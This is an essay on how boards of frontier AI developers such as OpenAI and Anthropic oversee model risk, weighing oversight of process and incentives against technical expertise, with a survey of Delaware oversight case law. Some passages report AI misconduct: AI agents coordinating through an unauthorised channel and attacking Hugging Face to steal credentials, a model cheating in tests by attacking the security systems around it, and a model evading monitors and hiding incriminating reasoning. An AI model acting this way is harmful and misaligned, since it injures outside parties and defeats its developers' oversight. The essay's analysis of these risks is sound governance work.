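# Overseeing process and incentives instead of technology as the board's role in AI risk

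## What a board does and how AI developers are governed

A board of directors holds final authority over a company's affairs. In a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), that authority extends to decisions with consequences well beyond the company and its shareholders, such as whether to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Many lawyers and governance advisers hold that directors can supervise these decisions without understanding the models, as long as management has sound processes for handling risk, bad news reaches the board, and pay and culture reward safety. This view is appealing because few directors are computer scientists and most boards already supervise work that their members could not do themselves. It is harder to defend when a decision depends on technical evidence that experts interpret differently.

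### What directors do and what they delegate

Directors act together, by vote, and usually meet only a few times a year. They appoint the chief executive and can remove them. They approve the company's strategy and its largest transactions, set senior executives' pay, and oversee the risks the company runs. The law attaches specific duties to that oversight. Directors delegate almost everything else. Managers hire the staff, build and test the product, sell it, and deal with most problems without the board hearing of them.

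A board does much of its work in committees. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General to set up separate committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors. An independent director neither works for the company nor has a relationship with it that could compromise their judgement.

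Outside directors are independent of management but have limited time to learn about the company, because they usually have another job, often a demanding one. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He brings relevant experience, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, but he cannot spend his weeks talking to its engineers. A director in his position learns about a model mostly from papers and presentations that managers prepare. Even honest managers may leave out something important, such as a test result that looked unremarkable to the person who wrote the summary.

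In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reports that employees then revolted, investors applied pressure, Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence of the limits on a board's information and power, because the directors had come to distrust Altman, their main source of information about the company, and their legal right to replace him gave them less control than it had appeared to.

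Companies in many industries divide up the work on risk so that their boards depend less on a single account of events. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies one such division, the three lines model, to AI companies. The people who build and sell products form the first line and manage the risks that come with them. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line. They are independent of management and give the board assurance, an independent check on whether a process operates and is effective. One known weakness is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett also found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, and the leading AI companies did not appear to have adopted it in 2022.

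### The risks, and the decision to release a model

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The severe risks that concern them are mainly misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm. For example, someone with basic scientific training might follow a model's guidance to make a known biological weapon, or use a model to find and exploit flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run on. Loss of control is when a model takes harmful actions that its developer did not authorise and cannot readily stop.

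An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gave a concrete, if limited, example of the latter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has assembled the published details. During internal testing, roughly 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's directors could hardly have known before its engineers did.

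Developers look for such dangers through model evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers may compare a model's answers with those of biologists, measure how much further novices get with its help, or have it try to break into software in an isolated environment. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, while a high score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI faced this last doubt when its model Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

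A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. These protections include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can get it to do. Nine policies also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires adequate safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical", which also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

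Before a release decision, staff evaluate the model, compare the results with the thresholds, and judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Someone with authority then decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. At OpenAI, this is the chief executive or a delegate. Testing cannot show that serious harm is impossible, so the decision-maker must always judge how much remaining risk is acceptable and how far to trust the evidence.

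### Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legally allows the board to consider harms outside the company when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a system. The founders did not think this permission was enough, so they added a second body.

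That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it owns a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust began with one of five board seats and gained more as time passed and the company raised money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example, and presumes that the notice exists so that the trust can act through its directors to prevent such a step.

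The trust formally controls Anthropic's board, but a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing shifts power further towards the founders, who can overrule the trust if they act together with employees. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, although Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields.

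The board has a safety and risk committee. In late October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research. To supervise model risk well, the committee must work largely by overseeing process and incentives, or rely on people who know the technology. The prospectus does not settle how far the board decides such matters. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in it for leaving release decisions to the directors.

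### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a business underneath it. In a restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights rather than the size of the foundation's holding, which was 26% of the shares at the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's.

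Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. This rule differs from Anthropic's balancing duty because the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

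The OpenAI Foundation's independence in practice is open to dispute, because most of its directors also sit on the commercial board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems act as people intend, on the same terms, and he also joined the committee. OpenAI has thus appointed technical specialists to the kind of role that Anthropic has given to experienced executives.

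There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that many other times its requests for information or data had led to delays. He reported no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. The group also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, had its own staff. Even a specialist on a board needs time and access to examine the evidence.

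### How a decision is made and whether it is right

In process oversight, a board supervises how management identifies, decides on and reports risk, without judging the technology itself. In technical oversight, the board itself judges the evidence about what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The release of Astra in September 2026 looks quite different under these two kinds of oversight.

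Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company slowed development, as its framework required, and tested further. On 1 September it concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also concluded that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

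A director overseeing process would ask whether the evaluations came before the release, whether the alarming result triggered the delay that the framework prescribed, whether people outside the development team had challenged the safeguards, and whether the safety committee heard in time to intervene. Some of the answers are reassuring. The warning did slow the work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But the director could also have found a serious fault without knowing anything about software. OpenAI was supposed to update its framework before it rated any model Critical, so that the necessary safeguards would be written down in advance. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had given Astra that rating without having written the update. The company was therefore still working out the standard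 Astra had to meet while the model awaited release.

Technical oversight starts from the test results. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and there are further safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. But the percentage alone does not show whether this is enough for a model with Astra's abilities. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

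OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) complicates this good news. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra had more control over this reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests with that instruction, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A sceptic could reply that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when the model is also better at hiding bad behaviour. A director who checked only that staff had run and reported both sets of tests would have found no problem. To decide how far the second set undermines the first, a director would need either to form their own view of the tests or to have a good reason to trust someone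 else's.

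## The argument for overseeing process and incentives

Most advice to boards favours trusting other people's technical judgement, as long as directors check how those people work and what they stand to gain. Applied to a frontier AI developer, the advice amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Directors cannot match the staff's technical knowledge, and what they learn dates quickly.
2. Directors can judge the quality of a risk process without that knowledge.
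3. A sound process makes sound decisions likelier.
4. Honest escalation, the passing of a concern upward to someone with the authority to act on it, brings the exceptions to the board.
5. Incentives and culture decide whether people follow the process.

The conclusion is that directors should oversee the process, the escalation of concerns, pay and culture, and leave the technology to management.

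Some of these premises matter more than others. Even if directors could master the technology, overseeing the process might be a better use of their time. But if they could not tell a good risk process from a bad one, the argument would leave them with little they were competent to oversee.

### Who makes the argument

Martin Lipton, a founding partner of the New York law firm Wachtell Lipton, gave boards this advice for years. After the financial crisis, Lipton, Neff and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* that boards "cannot and should not" manage risks from day to day, but should make sure that the processes the company's risk managers build suit its strategy and work as directed, and that the company fosters a culture of attention to risk. Wachtell Lipton's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (2024) gives nearly the same advice. It adds that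 not every board needs "subject matter expertise in all key risk areas", though it advises boards to consider gaps in their knowledge when they recruit.

The same view emerged in a dispute over cybersecurity. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that public companies disclose whether any of their directors had cybersecurity expertise. Supporters said investors needed this information to vote on directors. Opponents replied that cybersecurity was not intrinsically different from other risks that directors oversee without technical training, and that there were too few experts for every board to have one. The SEC (2023) dropped the proposal, concluding that managers design and run most of an effective cybersecurity process, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy "often effectively oversee management's efforts without specific subject matter expertise".

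Mitchell (2023) reports in *SEC holds firm on essential elements of new cyber rule* that the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body for directors, was pleased with the change. The NACD said the final rule placed disclosure of expertise at "the correct tier of responsibility", which it took to be management. But the SEC was deciding what companies must tell investors, so it did not have to show that boards without experts perform as well as boards with them.

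The law professor Pierluigi Matera has since extended the argument to AI. His *Algorithmic Oversight* describes the question a court would ask about a board as "procedural rather than technological". In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that the law does not require directors to understand the internal mechanics of machine-learning models. He is writing about the Caremark duty, which under Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting central risks and to act on what it reports. A board can meet that duty and still govern badly. Matera is also writing mainly about companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance, for example by filtering internal complaints. At a frontier AI developer, the AI is the product, and the board must worry about the harm it could do to people outside the company.

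### Why directors cannot keep up with the staff

Boards meet eight to 12 times a year, according to *Closing the Information Gap* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). An AI developer's evidence can change faster than that. OpenAI revised its view of Astra's cyber abilities within a month, so a director who had studied the model carefully in July would have had to start again in September.

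Extra effort by directors may not solve the problem. The Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, quotes a review of research on boards that discusses whether even qualified, motivated directors could monitor a company effectively on an ongoing basis. The review describes several barriers, all caused by the difficulty of processing so much information.

Fama and Jensen (1983) explain in *Separation of Ownership and Control* why companies delegate decisions that depend on "specific" knowledge, meaning knowledge that is detailed and hard to pass from one person to another. An engineer who has spent weeks testing a model knows which tools it had, which of its failures came from a bug in the test, and how hard anyone tried to draw out its abilities. A 20-page summary would leave out much of this. When such knowledge is spread among many people, letting them make the decisions is usually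 more efficient than moving the knowledge to the top of the company.

Directors' attention is also limited. In *Board Overload*, Shapira (2026) argues that boards with too much to do give too little attention to long-term strategy and systemic risk, so directors who spend an afternoon learning how model evaluations work may be neglecting something more important. He wants regulators to consider removing some rules that require boards to get involved in particular matters. He argues that regulators should tell companies how to behave and let them decide who does what.

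An experiment could refute the first premise. Researchers could train directors for a few days and then ask them to find known flaws in a set of evaluation reports. If the directors did about as well as the company's specialists, and still did so a year later on reports about newer models, the premise would be false. A board can also recruit specialists, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano. The premise would hold for these specialists only if they fell behind the company's staff after leaving daily research.

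### Judging a process and relying on it

A director can check some features of a risk process without understanding the product. Wachtell Lipton expects an effective process to identify the main risks in time, get the necessary information to senior executives and the board, influence the company's decisions, and be reviewed every three or six months. A director can check much of this by reading dated documents and questioning the people responsible. For example, it took no knowledge of software to notice that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without first updating its framework.

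Directors also have a reason to stay out of technical work that they could do. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting rewards accordingly. When managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, they may serve themselves at the owners' expense. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations control this problem by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and check them. A director who had helped to design a model's safeguards would later have to judge their own work.

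Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) summarise a similar argument for independent directors, that they are relatively dispassionate about a chief executive's proposals and so better able to monitor them. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Giunta and Suvanto use the boardroom phrase "Noses In, Fingers Out" for the rule that directors should monitor management without doing its job. They fear that AI will lead boards to break this rule unintentionally, because the technology changes quickly, affects many parts of a company, and is unfamiliar to most directors.

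On this theory, outside directors are experts in controlling other people's decisions. Fama and Jensen observed that most of them managed other complex organisations, and argued that they had an incentive to protect their reputation for this skill. Vas Narasimhan, the drug company chief executive on Anthropic's board, fits the description well.

Boards in other dangerous or complicated businesses already work this way. A US hospital's board appoints surgeons after considering the recommendations of doctors already on the staff, and few of its members could assess an operation themselves. Airline directors can follow incident rates, overdue maintenance and unfilled safety posts without knowing how to fly. Banks are a more mixed example. Wachtell Lipton notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed in response to the financial crisis, requires large bank holding companies to have a risk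 committee with at least one expert who has managed risk at large companies. Congress evidently thought general business experience was not enough, but it required expertise in managing risk rather than in any particular financial product.

These examples show that boards do oversee work they could not perform. To test whether they can oversee it well, researchers could show non-technical directors several companies' risk processes, including some that specialists had judged ineffective, without telling the directors which ones. If the directors could not identify those, the second premise would be doubtful. The hardest case would be a pair of companies with the same committees, deadlines and sign-offs, where one used tests too weak to detect a dangerous ability. If good processes usually differ from bad ones in details like that, a director would need technical knowledge to tell them apart.

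The third premise is that a sound process makes sound decisions more likely, though it can still produce a terrible one. A sound process makes people gather evidence before they commit themselves, gives critics a chance to speak, and sets the standard for release before anyone knows how much money a delay would cost.

The law's interest in process is not evidence that better processes reduce serious failures. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) points out that Delaware law does not make directors liable for flawed technology or imperfect outcomes. The law can therefore protect a board whose careful process ended in disaster. The claim would be false if companies with better processes had just as many serious failures as other companies doing equally risky work. Major AI accidents are too rare for that comparison, so researchers would probably have to count smaller errors,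 such as safeguards that outsiders broke soon after the developer had judged them adequate.

### Hearing about exceptions and shaping behaviour

Under the fourth premise, the board also hears from people who think the process has missed something, since no process anticipates everything. Wachtell Lipton advises that senior risk managers should know they can take an extraordinary risk to the board without waiting for the next regular report. At an AI developer, the head of safety testing might tell the board that a reassuring score came from a test that was too easy, so the directors would not have to discover the fault themselves.

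Fama and Jensen write that people who work together learn a good deal about each other's performance with almost no effort, and a board can use this information if it hears from more than one manager. For that reason, they expected boards to include several top executives and to ask lower-level managers about the executives' decisions. They also expected that no one could dismiss a top manager without the board's consent, so that one executive could not punish another for speaking up.

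The premise would fail if staff in many companies had known of a serious danger, had a clear route to the board, and still kept quiet or softened the message. It would also fail if nobody inside had recognised the danger. For example, until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, even an honest employee had nothing to report. A review of who knew what and when across many incidents could show how often dangers go unrecognised in this way, which a single incident cannot.

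The fifth premise is that incentives affect whether people follow a process when it gets in their way. A chief executive whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result generously. The directors can remove that reason without understanding the test, because they set the bonus. Fama and Jensen note that in every organisation of this kind, the board has the power to hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. Advocates of process oversight regard these powers as the board's strongest tools, and none requires technical knowledge.

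In 2009 Lipton and colleagues told companies to review whether their pay plans encouraged excessive risk-taking, and Wachtell Lipton's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (2011) treats risk management as part of how a company "measures and rewards its success". The 2024 memorandum warns that a rulebook that looks good on paper but is not followed will do harm. It cites the aircraft maker Boeing, where federal auditors found multiple cases of noncompliance with manufacturing control requirements. Wachtell Lipton concludes that a board must oversee both whether the company has risk systems and whether people throughout the company follow them.

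One could test this premise by studying companies that changed what they paid staff for, or how managers treated people who raised concerns. If compliance stayed the same, directors would have less influence through these tools than the argument implies. The premise would also be wrong if staff followed safety procedures equally well under very different pay schemes and cultures, perhaps because an outside inspector was watching.

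### How much a director needs to understand

The strong version of the argument holds that directors need no technical understanding, while the weak version holds that they need enough to ask questions and follow the answers.

Astra's refusal of 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests illustrates the difference. A director who accepted the strong version would ask whether someone independent had checked the figure and whether it met the standard set in advance. A director who accepted the weak version would also know that refusals are only one layer of protection, ask what the model did in the other 8.5% of cases, and notice if the reply didn't answer the question. Neither director would personally judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

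The strong version is simpler, but it is hard to find anyone who defends it outright. The SEC came close when it said directors often manage without specific expertise. Matera does not expect directors to master machine learning, but he says they must at least know where AI systems operate within the company's risk management and why they matter there. They may rely on experts, but they must reconsider that reliance from time to time. Avi Gesser and his colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton give several reasons against appointing a dedicated AI expert to a board. But in *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026) still want every director to have "baseline AI literacy".

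The NACD also holds the weak version, although it welcomed the SEC's retreat. *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (Kenny and Denzel, 2024) presents the findings of a commission the NACD appointed. One member said there had to be "a minimum standard of technology proficiency for all directors". The commission did not set that standard, because companies use different technologies, but it wanted directors to be fluent enough to ask about both the immediate and indirect consequences of a technical choice.

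Coleman and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Akerman, say the law requires directors to have "sufficient fluency" to evaluate management's risk assessments and recognise red flags, but not to become engineers or data scientists. They say directors should be able to tell whether management's account of the company's AI agrees with the technical record. Directors should also notice when the chief technology officer's statements are more cautious than the press release, and ask questions probing enough to produce answers that the minutes can record. In the lawyers' example of useful minutes, directors ask about a backlog in checking a model and request written answers within 30 days. Minutes that record only an "update" from the chief technology officer would, in their view, give the board no protection.

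Comparing a press release with an internal warning mostly takes careful reading, but comparing management's account with the technical record also requires the director to understand the record. Almost anyone can learn to ask whether a test was hard enough, but recognising a bad answer may require much of the knowledge that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The weak version is therefore difficult to pin down, because the more it requires of directors, the closer it comes to technical oversight.

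### The case for directors who know the technology

The rival view is that directors need fluency in the technology to oversee it effectively. Its supporters begin with the board's dependence on management. In *Board 3.0*, the law professors Gilson and Gordon (2019) argue that boards of part-time monitors have not kept up with changes in the businesses they oversee. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they describe these directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Such directors rely on management, whom they are supposed to check, for information from inside the company. A director who knows the technology is somewhat less dependent, because they can notice when a report omits a result it should contain and ask for it.

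Advocates of process oversight can answer that an independent expert could read the report for the board. But someone has to choose the expert, decide what to ask, and judge whether the answer settles the matter. The rival view is that directors who cannot do these things would still depend on someone else's judgment, even with an expert.

Another reason comes from finance, where nobody would accept a director who could not read a balance sheet but promised to check that the accountants had followed their procedures. Kenny and Denzel say boards already expect every director to understand the key financial reports, and should now expect proficiency in the technology the company needs. At a frontier AI developer, evaluation results are arguably as important to the board's work as the accounts. The comparison is limited, though, because accounting rules change slowly and most directors have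 read financial statements for decades.

Past failures are another reason for boards to oversee process and incentives. Gilson and Gordon observe that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and again after the financial crisis, lawmakers demanded more of boards whose structure had contributed to the trouble. If part-time generalist directors missed the problem once, giving them more to monitor may not help. Sharpe (2011) concluded in *Rethinking Board Function in the Wake of the 2008 Financial Crisis* that companies should put more weight on directors' expertise and involve boards in strategic decisions.

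Many people who advise boards on AI now say that directors need some fluency in it. The accounting firm EY says in *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) that directors need timely information from management and greater fluency of their own. The lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, call for a "robust understanding" of how AI affects the company. Most of this advice is for businesses that use AI, and it is compatible with the weak version. According to The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026), some commentators go further and say that boards need a specialised AI expert.

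Gesser and colleagues set out the difficulties with that proposal. Few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the other qualities a director needs. The rest of the board may also defer to the expert, challenge management less, and lose the incentive to learn. The NACD's commission also worried about relying on one person, so it wanted the whole board to become more proficient.

Gesser and his colleagues also say that only a very small percentage of companies have AI so fundamental to their business that they need an expert on the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly among them, so this objection does not apply to frontier developers. A stronger objection in their case is that people with deep AI expertise often have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to them. The candidates who best understand frontier models are likely to have worked for the company, one of its rivals, or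 both.

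## What company law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even if their offices are elsewhere. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making a decision. They must also act in good faith for the company's benefit under the duty of loyalty, which includes the Caremark duty to oversee central risks. Delaware law does not require directors to be experts in what the company makes.

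Shareholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. Because the board normally decides whether the company should sue, shareholders must first ask it to bring the case or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, and one way to show this is to allege facts that put those directors at serious risk of liability. Courts decide most oversight cases at this stage. They assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true, so a ruling that lets a suit proceed does not establish that the directors did anything wrong.

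### A system for reporting bad news

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid doctors for research and consulting. Some doctors referred patients to it whose treatment the government funded, and federal law forbade paying for such referrals. In August 1994 a federal grand jury indicted the company, and shareholders promptly sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees involved. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The shareholders and directors agreed to a settlement that gave the company little more than promises of closer supervision.

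Chancellor Allen approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) because he thought the shareholders' claims were extremely weak. The board had an ethics committee, the company had an internal audit plan and a written policy against paying for referrals, and its outside auditor had found no material weaknesses in its controls.

Allen also used the case to explain what directors owe. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Allen did not think this allowed a board to wait for bad news. Directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has information and reporting systems that give senior managers and the board timely, accurate information. They can judge for themselves how detailed these systems should be, and they need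 not know every part of the business in detail.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard ten years later in a case about AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. Two fraudsters had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme, and AmSouth failed to report the suspicious activity by the time federal law required. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, but its board had heard every year from its anti-money-laundering officer, and the board's audit committee had reviewed that officer's programme every quarter. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit against the directors because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the board.

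Holland wrote that directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, which includes knowingly ignoring a red flag. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Holland's reason was that the duty is one of loyalty, which directors breach by knowingly neglecting their job but not by carelessness alone.

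Allen had given more practical reasons for such a demanding test. He thought it made qualified people more willing to serve on boards, and that judges and juries were badly equipped to second-guess business decisions. In his view, a court should not hold directors liable even for a decision it considers "stupid" or "egregious", as long as they reached it through a rational process or in good faith. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that "directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors".

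### Mission-critical risks

The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in 2019, in a case about Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that had spread through the company's plants, killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board minutes from 2014 contained nothing about these results, although managers had told the directors that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

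In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) allowed the suit against Blue Bell's directors to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report to it on the subject. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits, and underwent regular government inspections. Strine answered that this showed only what managers were doing. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

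A mission-critical risk is one so central to the business that Delaware courts expect the board to monitor it directly. The danger posed by a frontier developer's own models would almost certainly qualify. A developer could have excellent evaluation staff and still be in Blue Bell's position if its board had no arrangement for hearing from them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, so it would be hard to bring a claim against their directors for lacking such an arrangement.

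Boeing's directors faced similar allegations after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in less than six months, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let the main claims against them continue in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton explains in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. The shareholders also alleged that the directors had ignored a warning. Zurn concluded that the first crash was a red flag about MCAS, the flight control system involved, "that the board should have heeded but instead ignored" (quoted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board safety committee and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering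 or product safety.

A board with expert members may still fail to act on what it hears. Clovis Oncology, a company with no drugs on the market, was testing a lung cancer drug called Roci while AstraZeneca developed a rival. The Clovis board included several people who had founded or financed biotechnology companies and a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted as responding only after a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk.

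In June 2014 managers showed the board a response rate of 58% and said that it would improve as patients had their second and third scans. The figure must therefore have included patients whose responses had not been confirmed by a second scan. A later slide included the word "Unconfirmed". The confirmed rate was only about 40%, but Clovis continued to give investors the higher figure.

Vice Chancellor Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, held that the shareholders had a valid claim because, if their allegations were true, the directors had ignored repeated signs that managers were breaking the clinical trial's rules and the associated federal regulations. The lawyers Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, highlight his view that boards must oversee a company's mission-critical operations "more rigorously" when outside regulations govern them.

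Of these cases, Clovis most resembles a dispute over model evaluations, because the warning was a technical detail in test results. The claim depended on the directors knowing what an unconfirmed response was, which was easy to believe because they had spent their careers in medicine and biotechnology. Generalists who had seen the same slide might have had a better defence, since a director cannot consciously ignore a warning without recognising it as one. The law may therefore put expert directors at greater risk of liability than generalists for the same inaction, which is an awkward incentive for an AI developer that needs directors who notice such details.

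### What counts as a red flag

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not replaced them. Shareholders sued again, but by then Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The directors had received reports on defective parts, missing records, misplaced tools and other problems. The shareholders described such reports over 95 pages of their complaint and called them red flags.

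Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the suit. She wrote that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and others had nothing to do with the door plug. Some described a continuing problem that managers were trying to fix. In 2023 managers told the board that their efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying production steps had not yet brought meaningful improvement, but Zurn did not think this required the board to step in.

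The judge was concerned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Her concern is sensible, because directors who could become liable just by receiving reports would have a reason to ask for fewer of them. But her approach also gives directors little legal reason to act on vague warnings. Boeing's board knew that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent the company formal notices about its compliance. The notices did not count as red flags because the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what they were about. An AI developer's directors could see "evaluation quality" rated amber every quarter without those ratings legally counting as a red flag.

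Boards depend on senior managers to pass on warnings, and in 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers have an oversight duty too. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run and to report red flags upward. Shareholders must show that an officer acted in bad faith, as they must with directors. Laster later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded with measures such as new policies and training.

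At an AI developer, this duty would apply to a senior officer in charge of safety testing, though probably not to the engineers who run the tests. An officer who deliberately kept an alarming result from the board could be personally liable.

### Relying on other people's expertise

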